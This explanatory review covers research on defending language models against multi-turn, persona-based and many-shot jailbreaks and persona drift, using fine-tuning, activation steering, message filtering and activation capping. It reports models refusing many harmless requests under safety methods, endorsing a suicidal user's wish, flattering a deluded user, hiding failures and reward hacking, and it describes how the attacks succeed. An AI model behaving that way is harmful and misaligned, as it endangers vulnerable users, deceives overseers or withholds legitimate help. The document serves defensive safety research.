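| Model and training | Safe replies | Safe replies, human-written attacks | XSB requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
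| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 75.9% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Trained to decide first | 90.4% | 58.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 59.9% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Trained to decide first | 93.4% | 75.2% | 56.8% |

Both models ended up refusing more than half of the harmless XSB requests, though Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. On Qwen, the version with a judge refused 42.6 percent of them and was safe 87.6 percent of the time. An older method, MUSE-D, refused 40.9 percent and was safe 85.7 percent of the time. At similar refusal rates, the new method therefore has little advantage on that model.

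One result bears on decay. With the two-line format in its system prompt, the untrained Llama gave in to at most 9 percent of direct harmful requests, even with 12 attempts at each. It gave in to 37 percent when requests from the same source came at the end of a multi-turn attack. Training cut the multi-turn rate to 1.2 percent, closing most of the gap, at least for the kinds of attack used in training. The requests were worded differently in the two tests, so the gap may not be due entirely to the preceding conversation.

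Most of the safety gain came from the decision line. With the assessment alone, the model was less safe on every set of attacks, and against human-written attacks it did worse than the original model. One reason may be that the model writes the decision again at every turn, directly before the reply. The decision line works like a reminder in the position where SafeEnd was most effective, but the model writes it instead of the developer.

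Seven turns is short, but it may cover the steepest part of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured. Nobody has tested Ma and colleagues' models at the 51st reply. Their attacks also followed fixed scripts, so the models are untested against an attacker who adapts.

Some researchers doubt that training data needs many turns. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model on pairs of replies to single requests, with a modified objective, and tests it on multi-turn attacks. The paper also cites evidence that trying variations of a single-turn attack gives attackers much of the advantage of a multi-turn one. If so, some of the apparent decay in safety comes from attackers having more attempts.

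*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* found that, for models that read both images and text, multi-turn reinforcement learning worked better after the model had learned to produce standard refusals. The older LLaVA-NeXT improved much more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers attribute to LLaVA-NeXT's weaker initial safeguards. A large gain from training may therefore reflect a weak starting point more than an effective method.

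### Putting the system prompt first

The meal planner's calorie rule needs a different kind of training, because the request that breaks it may be harmless by general standards. The model has to learn that the system prompt outranks the user. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, treat this as a constraint. The model should satisfy the user as well as it can, provided that its average score for following the system prompt, J, stays at or above a threshold τ:

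maximise J(user) subject to J(system) ≥ τ

During training, each reply gets roughly the score r(user) + λ·r(system), where another model supplies the two ratings separately. The weight λ changes after every step:

λ ← max(0, λ − η·(average r(system) − τ))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With τ = 0.7 and an average of 0.56, λ rises, so the system prompt counts for more in the next step. Once the average passes 0.7, λ falls and the user's wishes count for more again. A fixed weight would need retuning whenever the balance changed.

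Chen and colleagues trained five small models on 1,800 pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of which conflicted. On the conflicting test pairs, Qwen3-8B's score for following the system prompt rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and its score for satisfying the user rose from 0.27 to 0.72. Training Llama-3.2-3B only to follow the system prompt brought its system score to 0.85 but cut its user score from 0.35 to 0.21. Split-softmax, which needs no training, raised the system score by only 0.01 in four models and lowered it by 0.06 in the fifth.

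They also tested Qwen3-1.7B on jailbreaks, with and without a safety prompt. On one set, WildJailbreak, the safety prompt cut the attacks' success rate from 48 to 31 percent before HIPO training and from 42 to 23 percent after it. The training helped mostly because the success rate was lower even without the prompt, and it made the prompt only slightly more effective. With the safety prompt, the model refused 7.6 percent of harmless requests before HIPO training and 8.6 percent after it, compared with 28 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on good replies.

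Chen and colleagues measured attention just before the reply, in the heads that attend furthest back, and found that this training raised the system prompt's share from 82.2 to 82.7 percent. They take this as a sign that the model relies more on the system prompt, though they note that attention weights don't prove causes. The increase seems too small to explain the change in behaviour. If fading attention were the main reason models disobey system prompts, the training should have raised the share considerably. The share was also already high before training, though attention sinks may inflate it.

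These tests used one system prompt and one user message, so they don't measure whether the learned priority survives 50 rounds of conversation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs of autonomous work. OpenAI trained them to remember, and the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts", but the company gives no figures for how much longer.

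## Steering at every token over a long context

Activation steering applies the same change to the model's activations at every token, and later text cannot remove it. It therefore appears to avoid the weaknesses of reminders, which lose their effect soon after they leave the context, and of fine-tuning, after which a model may still lose track of its instructions over a long run. But the model's behaviour also depends on the accumulated context, including text it wrote while being steered.

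### Building the vector and adding it

The usual steering vector d is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. Software adds m times d to the model's activations, where m is the steering strength. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 2), then d would be (2, −1). Adding d once to the average harmless activation gives (3, 1), the average harmful one. Setting m = 0.5 moves an activation half as far, and m = −1 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. The vector includes every difference between the two averages, so if the harmful prompts were also longer, or mostly about chemistry, adding d would push the model towards length or chemistry too.

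Researchers also have to choose which layer and which tokens to steer. Bigelow and colleagues tried every second layer and found that a single layer worked best in each model, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some researchers add the vector to every token the model reads or writes, while others add it only to the tokens of the reply. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared the two methods in Llama-3.3-70B, using system prompts that told the model to hide a failure it had caused. The model's honesty score was 24 out of 100 without steering, 38 when they steered only the reply, and 75 when they steered every token. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins.

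### A constant push against growing evidence

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it held a belief about which of two characters it should play. Steering changes how likely each character seems at the outset, and examples in the context then count as evidence. For the unwanted character, their formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, a·m is the effect of steering at strength m, N is the number of examples, and γ scales their weight. The exponent α reflects the power law from many-shot jailbreaking, in which later examples add less evidence. If the nth example adds evidence in proportion to 1/n^α, the total after N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, a hundred examples provide ten times as much evidence as one.

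The crossover point, where the unwanted behaviour becomes more likely than the wanted one, is where the log-odds reach zero:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In this example, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so N* = 6² = 36 examples without steering. Protective steering lowers the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour. The table gives the probability of that behaviour at several steering strengths.

| Effect of steering (a·m) | No examples | 36 examples | 100 examples | 400 examples | Crossover |
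|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 50% | 98% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| −2 | 0.03% | 12% | 88% | over 99.9% | 64 |
| −4 | 0.005% | 2% | 50% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| −10 | below 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.25% | 98% | 256 |

In this model, constant steering delays the change without preventing it. Its effect resembles that of the ordinary safety training that Anil and colleagues studied, which raised the starting resistance but did not change the slope. To hold the probability at its initial 0.25 percent, the steering would have to grow stronger with the context, from −10 at 100 examples to −20 at 400.

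The conclusion depends on α being less than 1. If the weight of later examples fell faster than 1/n, the total evidence would approach a limit, and a strong enough constant push could outweigh it permanently. The conclusion also assumes that every example is evidence for the unwanted behaviour, whereas in a real conversation any good replies would be evidence for the wanted behaviour.

### How far the fit reaches

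Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of yes-or-no questions, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two nihilistic outlooks. For each set, they combined 29 steering strengths with 25 example counts from 0 to 128, which gives 725 average probabilities. Using four constants, a, b, γ and α, the formula predicted these averages with a correlation of 0.98 on data left out of the fitting. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

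The held-out data were groups of neighbouring steering strengths, so the test shows that the formula can predict the effect of a strength it was not fitted to. It does not show whether the formula can predict what happens in a context longer than those used in the fit. The longest of those had 128 one-word answers, so extending the curve to hundreds of rounds of conversation is a guess. One-word answers also don't capture any effects steering has over the course of a long reply.

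Most of the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 also gave a correlation of 0.98, but that model adopted the persona after only a few examples. If this holds for protective steering, the same amount of steering would offset fewer additional examples in a larger model.

Steering also works only up to a certain strength. The formula worked for m between about −3 and 3 on the first three question sets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the nihilistic ones. Beyond some point the answers moved towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples, so the model was no longer answering the question properly. In the worked example, if the model stopped answering properly beyond a push of −4, no usable strength could move the crossover past 100 examples. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini.

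Bigelow and colleagues built steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. The vectors' direction changed abruptly once a single example was present, and they steered less effectively than ordinary vectors scaled to the same length. The researchers do not yet have an explanation. The model may represent the difference between two kinds of behaviour differently once the context includes earlier exchanges, in which case a vector built from isolated prompts may not be the right one 50 rounds into a conversation.

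None of these experiments was meant to restore refusals, and neither was Ackerman and Panickssery's failed attempt to steer with vectors that marked a text's author.

### Twenty turns of conversation

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested steering in replies of ordinary length. They steered Qwen3-8B to bring a subject, such as islands or the texture of things, into every reply over 20 turns. They ran 30 conversations per method, with the same follow-up questions and at most 300 tokens per reply. Another language model judged whether each reply included the subject and whether it was fluent. The table compares the averages for the first three and last three turns.

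| Method | On target | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard additive steering | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT, a steering method that rescales activations | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| New method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| No intervention | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The standard vector, built from a difference of means, kept its influence on the subject throughout, but replies fell into loops of repeated text. With the system prompt, the model went on writing well but mentioned the subject less often. If a safety rule failed by producing repeated text, the failure would at least be obvious to the user, though a user in crisis would still get no help.

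The new method tries to remove whatever else the vector has picked up. It starts from the distance between the target's average activation and the average over all the subjects in the data. It then finds the directions in which the target's activations spread widely while those of the other subjects do not, by taking the leading eigenvectors of

A = S(target) − r · average of S(others)

where S measures how activations spread around the common average and r sets the penalty for shared variation. The steering vector is the part of the original distance that lies along those directions. To check that this works, Xenos and colleagues built vectors from data in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector lost 46 percent of its score, while the filtered one lost 12 percent.

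The 20-turn results warrant some caution. The researchers chose each method's settings for its performance on the first turn, so the standard method may have started with steering too strong to sustain. Only 65 percent of its early replies were fluent. The new method finished ahead of the system prompt by 80 to 71 percent, a small lead for 30 conversations. The system prompt was a single sentence with no later reminder. In a separate study of single replies, human raters and the judging model ranked the methods in the same order, but their fluency scores for individual replies correlated only weakly, at 0.19.

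Steering a model towards a subject also differs from steering it towards refusal. The model had to mention islands in every reply, so a constant push suited the task. A safety-trained model should refuse rarely, and a constant push towards refusal could make it turn down harmless requests throughout the conversation.

### How steering feeds back through the cache

The loops probably come from the way a model reuses its earlier computation. At each layer, the model stores a key vector and a value vector for every token in the key-value cache, and later tokens use these vectors when they attend to that token. If software adds the steering vector at layer 21, the layers above compute and store keys and values from the altered activations. At those layers, each new token is then affected both by the steering vector added to its own activation and by the stored keys and values of earlier steered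 tokens.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the effect of steering can grow even though the vector stays the same. Suppose the vector shifts each token by 1 toward the steered behavior, and the preceding text adds a fraction c of its own average shift. The total shift per token then approaches 1/(1 − c), which is 2 if c is 0.5 and 5 if c is 0.8. The context adds little early in a conversation, when most of it is unsteered, and more after 20 steered replies, when nearly all of it is steered.

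The words also remain in the transcript, and once a phrase has appeared several times, in-context learning makes it more likely to appear again. Xenos and colleagues also had the model always choose its most probable next token, which makes loops more likely, although the unsteered model stayed fluent under the same rule.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) calls the result of this accumulation "oversteering" and proposes editing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, instead of changing activations at every token. The edit still affects later tokens when they attend to the changed entries, but its effect doesn't accumulate. However, a single edit may have to compete with more tokens for attention as the conversation grows, much as a system prompt does.

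Steering less often may also help. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from expressions of doubt by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. The vector removed 99 to 100 percent of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, and repetition fell over the course of the answer. Steering within one long answer is easier, though, than steering through a conversation in which the user keeps bringing in new material.

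### Roles over 30 turns

Experiments that steer toward a role give a better idea of whether the intended behaviour lasts. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) built vectors for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. They subtracted the model's activations under its default prompt from its activations under a prompt that assigned the role, on the same questions. They then ran 18 conversations of 30 turns for each condition, and another model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role.

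| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B, turns 1–5 | Qwen2.5-7B, turns 26–30 | Llama-3.1-8B, turns 1–5 | Llama-3.1-8B, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Steering | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Both | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

The steered role weakened although the vector was as strong in the last turn as in the first. In Qwen, its rate of decline could not be distinguished from the prompted role's (p = 0.071). Combining the prompt and the vector in Qwen gave the strongest start but a faster decline, so the combination ended level with the prompt alone. In Llama, the steered role declined more slowly, but it started much lower and had less room to fall. In Qwen's last five turns, steering alone led by 13 percentage points in the share of replies fully in role, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues chose that window after seeing the first results and call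 the lead suggestive.

They also tested the cache explanation by keeping the cached keys and values from earlier steered replies in one version of the experiment. In both models, fit to the role declined with no detectable difference from ordinary steering. This suggests that cached steering is not always harmful, but it does not contradict the loops in the 20-turn test. The measure here was fit to the role, the researchers had chosen the strength to keep the text coherent, and 18 conversations would reveal only a large difference.

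A learned form of steering has the same weakness. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small added component to steer a model at adjustable levels. When ten requests formed one conversation, replies from the second turn on scored 0.65 lower on average than replies to the same requests asked separately. The component had learned from single replies, as most fine-tuned models do. After retraining with one to four unrelated turns placed before half of the requests, it scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, compared with 0.75 at turn 10 for the original. Longer training examples improve fine-tuned models in much the same way.

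### Steering only the tokens that need it

Adding a fixed vector shifts the activation of every token, including those that were already fine. Herbster and colleagues compared this with two methods that first check a token's projection, which is the position of its activation along the steering direction. Both methods leave the token unchanged if its projection is above a threshold supplied by a classifier trained on good and bad replies. If the projection is below the threshold, the target method moves it to a set value, and the mirror method reflects it to the other side. The table uses an invented threshold of 0, a target of 2 and a fixed push of 4.

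| Projection before steering | Fixed push | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

The fixed push moves a healthy token far outside its usual range but still fails to correct the worst one. The researchers multiplied the mirror correction by 3 or 4, which moved bad tokens well past the mirror point.

They tested all three methods in conversations between two copies of Llama-3.3-70B. The steered copy had a malicious system prompt throughout. The honesty test used 20 scenarios in which the steered copy played an agent responsible for a failure, and the other copy asked about one hidden aspect of the failure in each of five turns. The compassion test used 40 conversations of ten turns, in which the steered copy was told to be dismissive and the other copy played a distressed person seeking support.

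All three methods restored honesty across the five turns and compassion across the ten, but they differed in the quality of the writing. Under the fixed push, coherence declined over the ten turns of the compassion test, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to about 18 percent. Replies stayed coherent under the two selective methods. The mirror method produced the least repetition, and in the honesty test it was close to the unsteered model with an honest system prompt.

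They also measured the cost in general knowledge with MMLU.

| Method | MMLU under honesty steering | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Fixed push | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target method | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The target method did badly on honesty because ordinary text in Llama scores near or below the honesty threshold, so the method kept correcting tokens that needed no correction. Steering added no measurable computing time, with each token taking about 61 milliseconds with or without it.

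Selective steering could matter for long contexts because it adjusts to how far the activation has moved. In the model of Bigelow and colleagues, the log-odds of a behaviour depend on the projection, which examples push steadily in one direction. A fixed vector shifts the projection back by a constant amount, which enough examples can overcome. A rule that resets the projection to the same value would make the number of examples irrelevant, so in theory it could stop the decay. This requires the model's whole belief to lie along one direction at one layer, however, and later layers can still get information from the examples through attention. Activation capping relies on a similar idea, moving an activation back to a limit only when it leaves its normal range.

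The conversations do not test this prediction. Because steering worked from the first turn, the transcript filled with honest and compassionate replies, which would count as evidence for good behaviour. The harder case is when steering begins after the model has already given many bad replies. Still, the test with distressed users is closer to the situations that worry OpenAI than any of the persona questions are, even though a model played the user and the danger came from the system prompt.

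### Filtering messages by the state of the conversation

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025), "steering" means using software to filter each user message before it reaches the model, rather than changing the model's activations. The method can therefore be used with models available only through an API.

A small neural network keeps a summary of the conversation, a list of 768 numbers called the state. After each user message, it updates the state from the previous one and a vector representing the message. A second network reads the state and the next message, and estimates the chance that the reply will be unsafe. The software blocks the message if

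h + η ≥ 0

where h is the probability of an unsafe reply minus that of the most likely safe rating, and η is a safety margin. In one example, a user asks about heist films and edges towards a plan for a robbery. The first message scored −0.56, the third −0.001, and the message that finally asked for a plan scored 0.0002, so the software blocked it.

The researchers trained the networks on attacks against GPT-3.5 and tested them on other models, with conversations of up to eight user messages. The table shows the success rates of Crescendo and two other published multi-turn attacks before and after filtering with η = 0.001. The last column shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous.

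| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0% → 3.5% | 56.5% → 26.0% | 72.5% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 2.6% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% → 4.0% | 35.0% → 15.0% | 32.5% → 10.5% | 5.2% → 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% → 11.0% | 37.0% → 30.0% | 25.0% → 13.5% | 3.5% → 7.4% |

The filter helped in every case, though unevenly, but refusals of harmless requests more than doubled in all three models. The filter also interferes with ordinary use more than the XSTest results show. On MMLU, where a blocked question counts as wrong, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0 to 62.7, so the filter blocked about 28 percent of the questions the model would have answered correctly. With η = 0 the score was 85.1, but Crescendo attacks then succeeded 48.5 percent of the time and Opposite-day attacks 64.5 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in MMLU scores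 to the filter's training, which did not include general-knowledge questions asked outside a conversation.

They also prove that a conversation will stay safe if certain conditions hold at every turn, an idea from robot control. The proof assumes that the networks describe the conversation correctly and that the training attacks include the worst messages a user could send. Attacks still succeed a quarter of the time, so the conditions do not hold in practice. The filter also seems to weaken as conversations get longer. Against RedQueen, an attack not used in training, it worked less well in longer conversations, and the longest had only five turns.

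## Detecting persona drift inside the model and capping it

Correcting a model only when it leaves its usual character requires a direction that measures the drift and a limit at which to act. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find both. The researchers studied three models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

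### An axis built from 275 roles

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to come up with 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and five system prompts for each. Every model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work, since an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer it differently. Another model checked how fully each reply played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of the replies that played it, to get one vector per role. They also averaged the activations when the model answered as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none.

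The Assistant Axis at a given layer is the difference

v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

A reply's projection on this axis is a single number that is higher when the activations are more like the default assistant's. Measured this way, persona drift is a fall in the projection over a conversation.

Lu and colleagues found a similar direction from the roles alone, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant lay 3 percent of the way in from one end. This direction and the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean identical.

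Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them take on roles more completely, which showed that the axis affects behaviour. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering the models towards the assistant significantly reduced the success rate of persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without steering, these attacks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5 percent for the same questions without the character. The steered models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

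The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues took versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been trained to predict text and steered them towards the assistant end. When completing sentences such as "My job is to", the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants and less often in religious terms. Assistant training may place a model at one end of a range of characters it could already produce, which would explain why a conversation can move it back along that range.

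### Which conversations move a model

To see when persona drift happens, the researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, for every pairing of user model and tested model. The tested model had no system prompt, so any drift could not come from losing track of system-prompt instructions.

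Coding and writing conversations stayed mostly near the assistant end, although Gemma drifted in some writing tasks. Therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness moved all three models away from that end, whichever model played the user. The projection stayed high when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. It fell when they shared emotional vulnerability, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or say what its experience was like.

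Lu and colleagues also tried to predict each reply's projection from a vector representing the user's latest message. The message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the projection, but only 10 percent of the variation in how much the projection had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that the projection depends mostly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position.

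That conclusion may go too far, because a message late in a therapy conversation also shows that the conversation is about therapy, so it can predict a low projection that earlier messages caused. Changing the subject abruptly would separate the two explanations, and one example comes close to this. Qwen first played a broker of insider information, and its projection dropped. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in half of the attempts, although it had complied with earlier unethical requests.

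The conversation history still has some influence. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on what in a language model could count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took one of Lu and colleagues' conversations in which the user leads Qwen to say that it is conscious. They left the text unchanged but moved the stored keys and values of the model's own earlier replies about 15 percent towards the assistant end. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one called itself a language model every time. Over 12 other questions, the average score for the conscious-AI persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0 to 9 scale.

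Beckmann and Butlin call the experiment preliminary, and it used one model and one type of conversation. It suggests that the replies a model gives after drifting help keep it in the drifted persona, through their stored activations as well as their words. If so, preventing drift early should be easier than reversing it.

### Position on the axis and harmful replies

Playing another character is often harmless, so Lu and colleagues tested whether a lower projection goes with more harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten innocent questions to make 2,750 openings, and measured the projection of the model's first reply to each. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as one about ransomware attack strategies, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

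Openings with lower projections led to more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation in the rate of harm. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has adopted. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end. A low projection therefore seems to indicate that harm is possible but to be a poor measure of how much to expect.

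This experiment had only two rounds, and an instruction set the model's role. In the longer conversations, emotional talk lowered the projection, but the researchers did not report how often the replies were harmful or insert the same harmful request at several points. The evidence that drift in a therapy-like conversation causes harm comes from individual examples.

The projection could also serve as an alarm, and Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring it in deployed models. An alarm would change nothing in a healthy conversation, but requests for ironic prose or a poem in a character's voice would probably set it off too. Lu and colleagues give no false alarm rate.

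### How capping works

Activation capping corrects the projection whenever it falls below a limit τ. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activation h of each token with

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and v has length one. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds exactly enough of v to bring it up to τ.

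Suppose each activation has two numbers, with v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. An activation of (5, 2) has a projection of 5, which is above τ, so it does not change. An activation of (−2, 5) has a projection of −2, which is 5 below τ, so it becomes (3, 5). Its second number, which could represent the topic or the grammar, stays the same.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) writes the difference from ordinary steering in terms of the projection p before the change and p′ after it:

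constant push: p′ = p + s

lower limit: p′ = max(p, τ)

In that paper, "floor" means a lower limit and "cap" means an upper limit, so in those terms Lu and colleagues' method is a floor on how assistant-like the model is. The correction grows as the model drifts further, whereas in Bigelow and colleagues' model a constant push only delays the crossover point.

### Choosing the limit and the layers

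To set τ, the researchers tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 samples in which the models acted as themselves or as someone else. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving abilities, and was also close to the default assistant's average projection.

That makes the limit stricter than a normal range would suggest. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the limit, so capping changes them too, though usually only slightly.

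The percentile is also puzzling because the samples included a lot of role-play, so one would expect the assistant's average to be near the top of the distribution instead of a quarter of the way up. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, used the released settings for Qwen and describes them with a vector that points away from the assistant, so the percentile may count from the assistant end. Anyone applying the method to a new model should check which end the percentile counts from, because a limit at the wrong end would rarely take effect.

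Capping one layer had no useful effect, probably because later layers can recover the drifted character through attention. The researchers tried capping blocks of neighbouring layers, varying each block's width and depth. The best block was layers 46 to 53 of 64 for Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 for Llama. The researchers did not report capping results for Gemma.

### Fewer jailbreaks at little cost

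With these settings, capping cut harmful replies to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent. Without capping, the attacks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work. That is far more than when the same questions were asked without a persona.

Capping did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved a few scores. The fixed push that Herbster and colleagues tested, by contrast, lowered scores on all three of their benchmarks, although they steered towards different traits.

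The figures are probably somewhat too favorable because Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of limit and layers on the jailbreaks and benchmarks and reported the best. A new set of jailbreaks would give a fairer estimate. The benchmarks also did not measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the quality of fiction. One would expect capping to make fiction worse, because it is supposed to act on exactly the replies where a model takes on another voice.

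### Conversations with and without capping

The researchers also replayed several troubling conversations with capping on, keeping the user's messages the same and having the model write new replies. In the insider-trading example, the capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

In another conversation, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection fell as the user kept pushing. After the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen discussed AI consciousness in measured terms and encouraged healthier behaviour. The uncapped conversation resembles Allan Brooks's experience with ChatGPT but was far shorter.

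Two other conversations involved simulated users in emotional distress. One user told Qwen they were afraid to discuss a traumatic experience with anyone. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen promised to be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped model stayed supportive but guided the user towards other people.

The other user grew attached to Llama. Llama was cautious at first, then claimed a special relationship with the user, and its projection slowly declined. When the user spoke of wanting to leave the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. The capped Llama suggested that the user seek connection with others and recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim that its reply was the best possible one.

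These examples show that capping can change the replies that matter most, but not how often it does. The researchers picked conversations that had gone wrong, and a second attempt at one may go better by chance, even without capping. Ideally, they would have replayed each conversation many times with and without capping.

The correction was active from the first message, as in the tests by Herbster and colleagues. If someone turned capping on only after many bad replies, the software could reprocess the old transcript with capping, which would correct the stored activations that Beckmann and Butlin found to matter. But the bad replies would still be in the transcript, and the model could copy them.

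### Later tests of the axis

An independent test gave a less encouraging result. In coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B moved away from its usual assistant manner in all 57 sessions, by an average of 0.47 on their scale from 0 to 3. They then tried to push the model back using the axis Lu and colleagues had released. The model's projection onto the axis recovered as they pushed harder, but its score for assistant manner fell by 0.24.

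The test used a constant push at layer 32, whereas Lu and colleagues capped a block of eight later layers. It also covered only four strengths, including zero, and did not measure whether the steered text remained fluent. Still, it shows that restoring the projection does not guarantee restoring the behaviour, so a developer who monitored only the projection would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

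The coding results seem to conflict, since Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the assistant end. However, they used short chats, while Ding and colleagues used real sessions with long tool output. Ding and colleagues also asked the model about its preferences, and requests for self-reflection are among the messages that lower the projection. A model could therefore stay in character while fixing code but leave it when asked what kind of code it prefers.

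*Social Priors* tested capping on drift caused by training. Four fine-tuned versions of the model had all moved away from the assistant end, and the one trained on antisocial descriptions had moved furthest. Capping with the released Qwen settings did not change how strongly the models endorsed the worldview they had learned, so the drift apparently did not produce their new beliefs. Drift in conversations might behave differently, since conversations don't change the weights.

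The paper on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded, limits activations along other directions. It does this at one layer, for every token of the model's reasoning. An upper limit suppresses unwanted reasoning, and a lower limit encourages references to the developer's rules, which would otherwise be absent. The threshold is again a compromise, because a stronger effect requires changing more of the model's activations.

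### Harm that stays in character

Capping can only correct harm that occurs when the model leaves the assistant's character. A model can also harm users while remaining an assistant, for example by agreeing too readily with a mistaken plan or giving confident but wrong medical advice. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, requests for practical instructions kept the model near the assistant end, and many dangerous requests take that form. Harmful answers were rare near that end in their tests, but the harmful question came directly after one unrelated exchange, so the model had no chance to make a series of small concessions.

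A lower limit on the projection could stop many-shot jailbreaking at any length only if the harmful examples worked by lowering the projection. These examples usually show an ordinary assistant answering questions, so a model could copy them while its projection stayed in the normal range, and capping would have no effect. Chen and colleagues found that such examples moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, which is a different direction. A limit along that direction might be a better defence. Lu and colleagues did not test many-shot attacks, and their drift conversations ended after 15 turns, so the long-context case remains theoretical.

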